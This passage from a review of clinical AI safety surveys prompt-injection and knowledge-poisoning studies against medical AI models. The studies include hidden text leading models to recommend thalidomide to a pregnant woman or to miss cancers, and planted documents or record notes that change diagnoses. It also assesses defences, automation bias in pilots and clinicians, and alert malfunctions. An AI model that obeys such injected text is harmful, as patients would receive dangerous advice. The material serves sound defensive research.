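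Lee and colleagues then tried one scenario on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the flagship models at the time of the test in October 2025. They simulated a malicious program in a pregnant woman's browser that added hidden text to her first message to make the model recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini each recommended it in all five runs and Claude in four of five, while none of the models recommended it without an attack. Five out of five is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 48%, which would still be far too high for thalidomide. The experiment shows that hidden text can make the models give dangerous advice, but an attacker who controls the browser wouldn't need to manipulate the model, because they could also rewrite the answer on the screen.

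Attackers can also put instructions in an image. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used pictures from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including scans, endoscopy images and photographs of skin. They added text instructing the model to overlook the cancer, sometimes so small or faint that a person might not notice it. Such images could enter a hospital's system on a disc from an outside clinic, for example.

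| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The hidden-text attack made every model much worse at detecting cancer, but Reka Core already missed two in five cancers without it. The models date from 2024, and Clusmann and colleagues chose images with highly conspicuous cancers. Every image showed cancer, so the experiment could not test whether hidden text can also make a model report cancer in a healthy patient.

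In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 short videos of surgery and endoscopy, with tasks such as spotting a sponge or a polyp. They assumed an attacker who could add false text to the video between the camera and the model. The most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 80% of the time without an attack and 50% when the false text stayed on screen throughout. Its accuracy remained above 70% when the text appeared only briefly, at the start or end. Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 70% to 16% when the text stayed on screen throughout.

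False text on the videos made the models miss real bleeding and report bleeding that wasn't there. On ten videos without bleeding, Qwen's accuracy fell from 70% to 3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally flagged a problem with the text, which would give the team a reason to look again.

### Documents that the model looks up

Many tools search a library of guidelines, articles or earlier cases and give the model the best matches along with the question. An attacker who plants a false document in the library needs the search to find it and the model to follow it:

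$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a benchmark for prompt injection in medicine, measures the second factor. In these tests, the search results always include a false document. Another language model rates each answer for clinical harm on a scale from 0 to 4. The attack counts as successful if the rating is at least 2, and the harm counts as severe if the rating is at least 3.

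The benchmark reports attack success and severe harm separately because a model can follow an attacker without endangering the patient much, for example by repeating a false citation but still giving tolerable advice. Conversely, a polite answer with the usual disclaimers can recommend a dangerous dose. Attacks using false documents succeeded 59.4% of the time against both Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but the rate of severe harm was 1.6% for Qwen and 37.5% for Llama.

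The choice of measure can also change which defence looks best. One defence, which cleaned both the question and the documents, slightly raised the attack's success rate against the medical model MedGemma-27B, from 56.2% to 57.8%, but severe harm fell from 26.6% to 9.4%.

The exact rates may be unreliable. The benchmark contains 9,697 cases, but most are harmless or borderline questions, and the percentages for false documents appear to be based on only 64 cases per model. The model that rated the answers produced malformed output in more than a quarter of its ratings, and the main results count all of these as harmful. This is cautious for a safety test, but it could considerably exaggerate the danger. The main results also don't show how often the models give harmful advice without an attack.

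Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also included the search step in their tests, using libraries that pair medical images with text. The attacker could add entries and had a sample of the library's contents, but couldn't see users' questions or the model's internals. The false entries, which made up less than 1% of the library, combined plausible but misleading text with slightly altered images that the search was likely to match with many different patients. Across five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, performance fell by 8.78% on average.

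Poisoning had a large effect on a small share of the questions, which the average score does not show. In one test, GPT-5 classified tissue samples from bowel cancer patients, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. It scored 92 with a clean library and 77 with one poisoned with false entries. On the questions where the search had found a false entry, it scored 0.

GPT-5 scored only 45 on the tissue samples without a library, which was worse than with the poisoned one. On one set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, however, it scored 81 with a clean library, 75 with none and 70 with the poisoned one, so the hospital would have done better to turn the search off. Filtering out unusual entries, or entries whose image and text didn't match, made little difference to how often the search found the false ones.

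### Defences and their costs

The simplest defences are to tell a model to be more careful or have it check its own work. Clusmann and colleagues had a second copy of each model look for malicious content in the image and review the first answer, but this didn't help significantly. Instructions to behave ethically reduced the attack's success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but did not protect the other three models.

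Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase each question to try to disrupt whatever the attacker relied on. With GPT-4o as the target and an attacker who didn't know about the defence, this lowered the success of hidden instructions by 33 percentage points and of poisoned fine-tuning by 43. When the attacker also used rephrased questions during the fine-tuning, the reduction was only 10 points.

Defences can also make a tool less useful. In tests by Lee, Jang and Choi, cleaning both the questions and the documents raised the share of harmless questions that the medical model Meditron-70B refused from 16.0% to 33.6%. The share hardly changed for Qwen-2.5-72B.

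Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, redesigned the system surrounding the model. The system writes hospital reports, some of which include a COVID-19 diagnosis based on an X-ray. In the original design, a single AI agent had access to all the tools and data. Kearns split the work among several agents, gave each only the data and tools it needed, and blocked all other tool use. Kearns also moved prompt construction to the server, where users can't alter the prompts. Kearns tested both designs with five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

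After the redesign, the success rate fell from 31% to 10% for attacks through looked-up records and from 42% to 25% for attacks through free-text fields in the patient's record. The share of accurate reports rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, so better security doesn't have to make a tool less accurate. But Kearns wrote the attacks and compared the new design with an insecure one, so a hospital that already has a reasonable design would probably gain less.

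The redesign stopped almost all attempts to leak data, misuse tools or replace the report. It did little against attempts to change the diagnosis through free-text fields, which succeeded in 23 of 30 trials before the redesign and 22 of 30 after. An agent that writes a diagnosis has to read the patient's record, so restricting its access can't remove this risk. Of the 35 attacks that still worked, 32 changed the diagnosis, which is the most dangerous kind of failure for a tool that advises doctors.

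In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) focused on false notes in the record. They first tested whether teams of AI agents that discuss a case would catch such notes. The teams didn't consistently catch them, because all the agents read the same record. In one team based on Llama-3.3, most agents agreed on a wrong answer for about one in five records without an attack and almost two in three under attack.

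But when the researchers took a false note that the system had followed and asked the same model whether the patient's findings supported it, the model rejected the note 84–89% of the time. They built a defence from this observation. After the system answers, a small model sorts the sentences of the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. A larger model then checks whether any judgment supports the system's answer. If one does, the larger model compares every judgment with the findings alone, so that a false note can't serve as evidence for itself. The program deletes the judgments that fail, and the system answers again.

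In one case, a false note citing expert consensus led the system to recommend reassurance for a newborn exposed to HIV. The check removed the note because the findings didn't support it, and the system went back to recommending preventive medication.

Sakib and colleagues tested the defence on 591 exam questions with eight kinds of attack. MDAgents and MedAgents are two designs for teams of agents:

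| System | Attack success without a defence | With the best earlier defence | With the new defence | Accuracy without an attack, before and after adding the new defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8, single model | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% | 90.9%, 90.5% |
| Qwen3.8, MDAgents | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% | 89.3%, 89.0% |
| Qwen3.8, MedAgents | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% | 90.4%, 90.0% |
| Llama-3.3, single model | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% | 83.2%, 82.9% |
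| Llama-3.3, MDAgents | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% | 81.4%, 81.2% |

An attack counts as successful if the system would have answered correctly without it but gives the attacker's answer instead, so attacks can be compared with ordinary errors. MDAgents with Qwen gets 10.7% of the questions wrong on its own. An attack on every record would switch 26.8% of the other 89.3%, adding errors in about 24% of all cases. With the defence, it would add errors in only about 3%, far fewer than the system makes on its own. But the researchers chose the wrong answers at random, whereas a real attacker could choose the most harmful one.

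The defence also worked on questions from other researchers. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,932 medical questions with misleading context that varies both the false claim and its supposed source. On three sets of these questions, the defence cut the attack's success rate against MDAgents with Qwen from 25.5–36.1% to 3.8–5.4%.

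The defence costs about $2 per 1,000 records and hardly affects accuracy on records without planted notes. Its larger drawback is that it also deletes correct notes that the model can't confirm, so the system loses the most help on the hardest questions. A correct expert note raised the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen from 89% to 98% without the defence, but only to 93% with it. On the hardest set of questions, a correct note raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the defence, but only to 52% with it.

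Attackers who could see the system's answer and rewrite their text up to five times still succeeded in 27–35% of cases, compared with 54–84% without the defence. The defence also does not check whether the findings are correct, so it would not detect an altered laboratory value, such as the false glucose reading of 14 in the earlier example. The hospital has to protect such values at their source.

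### From a wrong answer to a harmed patient

These experiments all assume the attacker already has access. Sakib and colleagues state that they don't study how false text gets into a record. Kearns suggests some routes, including a compromised staff account or another system that feeds the record, but doesn't test how hard they are to use. The experiments also end once the system gives the wrong advice.

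Suppose an attacker's text reaches one record in 10,000 and the model follows it 94% of the time. The hospital's prescribing software then stops 80% of the dangerous orders, and clinicians catch half of the rest. The attack would harm about nine patients per million records:

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.94 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 \approx \frac{9}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Of the numbers in this calculation, only the 94% resembles anything these experiments measured. The calculation also treats the attack as random, but an attacker who wants to harm one particular patient needs access to only one record and can choose a drug that the software doesn't check.

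Hospital filters are probably best at stopping the most shocking advice. A pharmacist would almost certainly question thalidomide for a pregnant woman. But in one of Lee and colleagues' scenarios, a patient with high blood pressure gets a recommendation for red ginseng, which a pharmacist may never see. An unnecessary scan might not look suspicious to anyone.

The test cases are also simpler than real ones. Sakib and colleagues point out that real patient records are longer than exam questions and spread over many notes. This could make a false sentence less influential or harder to find.

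The results also may not apply to the newest models. None of these studies tested the flagship models of late 2026, and evidence is mixed on whether newer models resist attacks better. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more resistant than Gemini 1.5 Pro in the surgical videos, but Yang and colleagues found Llama-3.3 easier to attack than the older Llama-2 models.

No clinician took part as a user in any of these experiments, so the results can't show how often a doctor would act on the wrong advice. Lee and colleagues expect patients to be worse than professionals at spotting invented evidence. A patient who asks a chatbot for advice at home also has no prescribing software or pharmacist to catch the error. The laboratory rates are therefore probably closest to the real risk for these patients, once an attacker has access.

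## Experiments with pilots and clinicians who are given wrong advice

In experiments where researchers plant errors in a system's advice, many pilots and clinicians follow the wrong advice. Others stop using the system, which can also be dangerous because they may need it later.

### How three cockpit systems advise a crew

Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020), in *A View from the Cockpit*, simulated attacks on three systems that leave pilots different amounts of choice. The traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to predict whether any will come too close. If one might, the crew first gets a traffic advisory: the other aircraft turns amber on the display and a voice calls "traffic". If the other aircraft keeps approaching, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate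 these instructions automatically, so a crew that disobeys could fly into the aircraft it is supposed to avoid. Pilots must therefore follow a resolution advisory within seconds. They can set TCAS to give traffic advisories only, or to standby, which turns it off.

The ground proximity warning system uses radio pulses to measure the aircraft's height and how fast the ground is getting closer. If that rate is too high, a voice calls "Terrain, Terrain, Pull Up", and the crew must normally climb steeply at once. When the aircraft is less than 1,000 feet above the airfield, a crew that is fully certain of its position may ignore the alarm and land.

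The instrument landing system gives pilots guidance that they can choose not to follow. One radio signal shows whether the aircraft is left or right of the runway's centreline. Another, the glideslope, shows whether it is above or below the correct descent path, usually at an angle of 3 degrees. The crew can abandon the landing and try again, which pilots call a go-around. They can also check the glideslope against lights near the runway, which appear as two red and two white when the aircraft is on the correct path and four white when it is too high.

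TCAS messages carry no proof of who sent them. The landing system's transmitter normally shuts down or alerts controllers if its own signal drifts too far, but this monitoring isn't designed to detect an attacker's transmitter nearby.

### Thirty pilots under simulated attack

Smith and colleagues recruited 30 airline pilots who were qualified on the Airbus A320 or had been in the past few years. Each flew alone on a simulator built from two gaming computers. After a practice flight, they made three flights of about half an hour, each with a different attack. The pilots knew the study was about cyberattacks, but not which systems would be affected or when. The imagined attacker had up to $15,000 worth of radio equipment and wanted to disrupt flights, not crash them.

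| Attack | Immediate response | Pilots who gave up the system | Pilots who felt the aircraft was less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False ground alarm | 20 of 30 went around | 12 switched it off | 14 |
| False nearby aircraft | 29 of 30 obeyed the resolution advisories | 11 switched TCAS off | 28 |
| False glideslope | 26 of 30 went around | 11 stopped using the landing system | 19 |

The ground alarm went off during the landing approach, about 500 feet above the ground. Of the ten pilots who landed anyway, seven had recognised the alarm as false, and five said they could ignore it because the weather was good. The alarm sounded again on the second approach, and only one of the remaining 20 pilots went around. Eight landed with the alarm sounding and 11 switched it off. The pilot who went around switched it off on the third approach.

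In the TCAS attack, up to ten nonexistent aircraft approached during the flight. On average, pilots obeyed 4.5 resolution advisories, climbing and descending steeply, before switching to traffic advisories only. By the end, 15 pilots were in that mode, 11 had turned the system off and four still had it fully on. Three of those four suspected that the alerts were false but thought changing the setting was too risky, and the fourth didn't know that the simulator allowed it. Six pilots made extra manoeuvres to avoid the false traffic, and two returned to the departure airport.

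Most pilots worked out that the aircraft weren't real, for example because air traffic control couldn't see them. Some said they normally get one resolution advisory a year at most. But the pilots had no checklist for false alerts, so they had to improvise. This attack was the hardest of the three to carry out, although crews near Washington received false alerts in 2025.

In the third attack, the false glideslope led to a point 2.05 kilometres too far along the runway. At an angle of 3 degrees, this put the aircraft about 107 metres too high. Four pilots saw that they were too high, corrected their path by eye and landed on the first approach. The other 26 went around, on average at 930 feet, just over a minute from landing. Many said everything had seemed fine until the runway lights came into view.

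After going around, eight pilots used only the landing system's left-right guidance and six landed by eye. Eleven avoided the system entirely and used satellite navigation or radar guidance from a controller. The glideslope attack was easier to manage than the TCAS attack partly because pilots had these alternatives.

Every pilot landed safely, but 30 flights without an accident are compatible with a true accident rate of up to about 10%. The weather also helped, because in fog the pilots might not have seen the lights until it was too late to do much about a false glideslope. Some pilots pointed out that a glideslope ending short of the runway would be far more dangerous, because the approach could look normal until very late. Smith and colleagues also expect that participants were more alert than usual because they knew the topic of the study. On the other hand, a real crew has two pilots,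 and 26 of the 30 participants said the simulator setup had limited them at least somewhat.

They also cite two earlier cockpit studies. In one, pilots monitored their instruments less well during an attack on ground-based navigation, though warnings helped. In the other, crews faced several attacks during a flight and noticed most but not all of them.

### Clinicians shown faulty advice

Experiments with clinicians are usually larger but simpler, because participants read about a patient and give a diagnosis. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States to decide whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. Each participant saw some cases without AI advice, some with advice from an ordinary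 model and some with advice from a deliberately biased one. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely if the patient was 80 or older (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). Half the participants also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on.

| | No advice | Ordinary model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without heatmaps | 73.0% | 75.9% | 61.7% |
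| Accuracy with heatmaps | 73.0% | 77.4% | 63.9% |

The harm from biased advice was almost four times the benefit from ordinary advice. On these figures, clinicians who weren't shown heatmaps would do better without the tool if more than about one case in five came with biased advice. The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but didn't significantly reduce the harm.

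An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in breast screening, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. An attacker could build trust the same way, by waiting to tamper with a tool until its users rely on it.

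Language models can mislead doctors too, even those trained to question them. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The half given the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while the half given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

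After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the errors must have lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice may have been larger. The trial had no group without AI and none without training, so it can't show whether the course helped.

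A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as a tool may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) accounts for this by comparing consultations in which an AI tool's suggestions were shown with others in which they were generated but hidden. The study involved 13 family doctors and 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the tool was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. The tool's influence therefore accounts for at most the 17-point difference, which was not statistically significant. Across correct and incorrect suggestions, showing them raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. At least one author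 is affiliated with the tool's manufacturer.

When the AI is accurate, few people come to harm. In a trial with pathologists reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Adopting its errors caused harm in 12 readings, which is 0.2% of the total but 10% of those in which the model was wrong. If an attacker made every prediction wrong and pathologists adopted errors at the same rate, harm would occur in about 526 readings.

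### Explanations, citations and warning lights

Explanations could help clinicians catch errors, but can also make errors more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked without AI, while others saw GPT-4's answer alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. Neither of the other formats made a statistically significant difference.

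However, the reasoning didn't make radiologists much better at rejecting wrong answers. They followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25–31% of the time with the answer alone. With the list, they followed the wrong first choice 63–80% of the time. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, which probably explains part of the benefit. The wrong diagnoses were GPT-4's own mistakes, and an attacker could write a more persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis.

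Citations had a similar double effect in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions, saw the answer and sources of an AI tool, and could then change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. What they did depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one source supported the tool's answer:

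| Situation | No source seemed to support the tool | A source seemed to support the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, tool right: adopted the correct answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Physician right, tool wrong: kept the correct answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The physicians themselves judged whether each source supported the answer, so some may have seen support because they already believed the answer. If the effect is real, it matters for attacks that plant false documents in a tool's library. The tool could cite the planted document as its source, and a physician who checks the citation would find that it supports the wrong answer.

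The physicians in this study had to commit to an answer before they saw the tool's, but they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers when the tool was wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues that compared AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both approaches improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

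A more targeted remedy is to warn physicians about particular recommendations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three other models. Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

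The traffic light helped with errors that the researchers had inserted into ChatGPT's recommendations. If an attacker instead put a false note in the patient's record, the note might distort the three models' ratings as well as ChatGPT's recommendation. The light could then turn green for the wrong advice, which would probably make physicians more likely to follow it.

### Leaving sound advice unused

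Physicians also ignore advice that would help them. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had 101 US physicians write treatment plans for difficult cases, some with GPT-5.4 and some without AI. The physicians did better with GPT-5.4 but still worse than leading models alone, and they often left out good recommendations it had given them. Adding all of its suggestions to their plans would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial with 50 physicians, in which access to GPT-4 had almost no benefit. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

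During a suspected attack, people may go further and stop using a system altogether. *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity* (Straw, Brass and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop where 52 people, including 20 clinicians, discussed how they would respond to invented emergencies. In one, an attack had compromised a hospital's drug pumps and laboratory systems. In another, malfunctioning ventilators sent patients into cardiac arrest.

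The clinicians usually responded by disconnecting the technology. They proposed turning off the drug pumps and delivering medicines by counting drips, as hospitals used to do, but worried that younger colleagues might not know how. They discussed taking every patient off the ventilators, and a group dealing with a hacked epilepsy app expected staff to tell the patient to avoid the app or even the phone. They recognised that a shutdown could be unnecessary and cause more harm than the attack. However, clinicians tend to trust devices completely until they have a reason for suspicion. One participant said that "99.9% of clinicians wouldn't expect a device to fail", and Straw and colleagues note that staff may believe a glucose reading over the patient's symptoms. The workshop recorded what people said they would do, which may differ from what they would do on a busy ward.

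The same attack can lead users first to follow false advice and then to abandon the system. In the TCAS experiment, most pilots obeyed several false instructions before turning the alerts down or off. After that, they could no longer get instructions from TCAS for avoiding a real aircraft. Whether they were wrong to turn the alerts down or off is debatable, since the false alerts were distracting and the steep manoeuvres carried their own risks.

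A remedy for overreliance on a tool can worsen underreliance, and vice versa. In the dermatology study, physicians adopted the tool's answer in 110 of the 171 decisions where they were wrong and the tool was right. They gave up their correct answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where they were right and the tool was wrong. If a general warning to distrust the tool halved both kinds of change, it would prevent 8 or 9 errors but also 55 corrections.

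If an attacker changed the tool so that the 171 and the 48 swapped places, physicians would, at the same rates, make about 31 corrections and give up about 61 correct answers. The same warning would then prevent about 30 errors but only 15 corrections. A general warning is therefore useful during an attack but harmful in ordinary use, at least if both kinds of error are equally serious. A warning about specific advice can avoid this trade-off, but only if it is accurate.

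Nearly all the pilots in Smith and colleagues' study thought simulator training for cyberattacks would be valuable, but some warned that it must not teach crews to ignore or distrust their systems. A pilot who pauses to question a resolution advisory could lose the few seconds needed to avoid a real collision.

### What human oversight can count for in a safety argument

An assurance case might include the claim that a wrong recommendation is acceptable because a clinician reviews it. The experiments suggest that this review reduces risk, but often by less than people might assume. In the dermatology study, physicians who started with the right answer kept it in 31 of 48 cases when the tool was wrong. If that rate held elsewhere, review would cut the errors that get through by a factor of about 2.8. When a source seemed to support the wrong answer, the factor was only about 1.5. An assurance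 case that depends on review stopping 99% of errors, a factor of 100, would need much stronger evidence.

In the earlier illustration of an attack on hospital records, clinicians were assumed to catch half of the dangerous orders that get past the prescribing software. If they caught only 34.8%, the number of patients harmed would rise from about nine to about 12 per million records. Even with no human review, it would be about 19.

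Human review is most credible when the reviewer can check the advice against something the attacker doesn't control. Pilots could compare the false glideslope with the runway lights, and ask controllers about aircraft that appeared only on TCAS. But a doctor who relies on the same altered record as the tool has much less to check its advice against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often. A test with senior specialists may therefore overstate how well more junior staff on a night shift would perform.

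Missing advice is harder to notice than wrong advice. Wu and colleagues found that omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in AI recommendations, and pointed out that a trusted but incomplete answer looks just like a complete one. Most of the experiments with planted errors used wrong diagnoses or ratings, so they don't show whether a doctor would notice that a summary had left out an allergy.

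A developer can make the claim about human review testable by stating, for example, that nurses on a normal shift take a fingerstick reading before giving a large insulin dose in at least 95% of cases where the screen and the patient's symptoms disagree. A simulation could measure this with both random faults and errors an attacker has chosen to look plausible. It would also need cases with correct advice, to show how often nurses delay or refuse a dose that the patient needs.

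If the safety argument relies on people switching off a compromised system, it also has to cover what they do next. Pilots who stopped using the landing system had other ways to land that they had practised. A hospital that plans to switch from its drug pumps to hand-counted drips needs enough staff who can do this safely, and a way to decide when the pumps are fit to use again.

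## What records of clinical systems in use show

Researchers can study how decision-support systems fail in real care using hospitals' alert logs, checks of whether predictions came true, and reports that manufacturers and hospitals send to regulators. These records document many failures, some of which lasted for years, but they are poorly suited to distinguishing accidents from attacks.

### Alerts that stop without anyone noticing

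When a researcher demonstrated the electronic record system of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in February 2013, an alert didn't appear for several test patients. It was supposed to suggest a thyroid test for anyone who had taken amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid, for at least a year. The drug's internal code had changed from 40 to 7099 more than three years earlier, but nobody had updated the alert. Patients who were already taking the drug kept the old code, so the alert still worked for them and the number of alerts fell only gradually.

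Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated this failure and three others at the same hospital. They estimated how many alerts should have appeared from the trend in normal periods:

| Alert | Cause | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | Drug code changed in another part of the system | 9,774 alerts missing (29% of those expected) | Over 3 years |
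| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two stray conditions to the rule | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days |
| All reminders | Software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days |
| Drugs to prevent clots in heart patients | An outside drug database failed after a server restart | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days |

The number of affected patients is lower, because the same alert can appear several times for one patient.

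Users reported the extra alerts almost immediately, including suggestions after the upgrade that a two-month-old boy have a mammogram and a cervical smear. But the two failures that removed alerts went unrecognised for more than a year. The researchers discovered that the lead alert had stopped only when they graphed the history of all 201 active alerts, and by then it had been working again for some time. An attacker could therefore do more lasting harm by removing warnings than by adding false ones.

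Automatic monitoring of the daily counts would probably have caught the lead failure within days, since about 208 expected alerts a day were missing. The amiodarone failure would have been harder to catch because the alert applied only to patients who had taken the drug for a year, so the failure had no visible effect in the first year. An attacker could imitate this pattern by disabling an alert only for new patients.

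Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Users' reports had revealed malfunctions at 24 of the hospitals, but ongoing testing had revealed them at only nine. None was totally confident that their hospital could catch every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence. The sample was small and not representative, and officers could report only the malfunctions they knew about.

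Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) found in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* that the same patterns of alert malfunction recurred across organisations and record systems, often after changes to codes, software upgrades or moves between computing environments. A 2022 case series, *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describes nine malfunctions involving how a drug enters the body. Some produced false alerts and others suppressed real ones.

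Few of these studies follow a failed alert through to a prescription. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* (Prictor, 2022) describes an exception at a large hospital in Korea, which had installed software to block excessive doses of high-risk drugs. Doctors still placed nine orders above the maximum dose. The hospital then found and corrected an error in the program, and no more such orders appeared. Prictor's legal analysis, which concerns Australia, concludes that the duty to intercept a tool's mistakes still falls mainly on the clinician, which is hard to fulfill when the mistake is a missing warning.

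### Poor predictions without a malfunction

Software can also work as designed and still give bad advice. Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, makes a widely used model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer had reported an accuracy score of 0.73 to 0.83, but outside researchers measured 0.63 in a test published in 2021. The score is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Another study found that sepsis alerts more than doubled in the weeks after hospitals admitted their first COVID-19 patients, whose symptoms the model did not easily distinguish from those of bacterial sepsis.

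These figures describe the model as it was then and can't be used to judge current versions. Some clinicians still find sepsis alerts unhelpful. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, based on interviews with 15 clinicians at Brigham and Women's, one said of the hospital's alert, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." The study doesn't name the alert's supplier, and one person's opinion can't show how accurate the alert is.

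A doctor treating one patient usually can't tell that a model is performing badly. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, give the example of a model that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. One in five such patients should be healthy, so the estimate isn't necessarily wrong. But if the model gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is performing badly.

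An attacker who changed risk scores only slightly would be hard to detect for the same reason. If someone lowered every sepsis score by a tenth, a few more patients would fall just below the alert threshold, and each missed case would look like an ordinary error. To notice the change, the hospital would have to compare predictions with outcomes for many patients, or compare the running software with a trusted copy.

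### Adverse-event reports and recalls

In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to devices with AI functions. Of these reports, 91% described malfunctions and 9% described injuries.

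A blood glucose monitor and a system that identifies microbes together accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. These products may have had more users, or manufacturers that were more diligent about reporting, so the high count doesn't show that they were especially dangerous. Many of the reports on the glucose monitor described user errors, such as using expired test strips. A remote patient monitor had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that failed to reach the intended recipients.

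Counting deaths and injuries without reading the descriptions also means counting some harm that the software didn't cause. The only two deaths in the 943 reports involved users of the glucose monitor, but neither death was connected to the device in the report. One report classified as an injury described a heart scan analysis that wrongly came back negative, which the manufacturer traced to a human analyst rather than the software.

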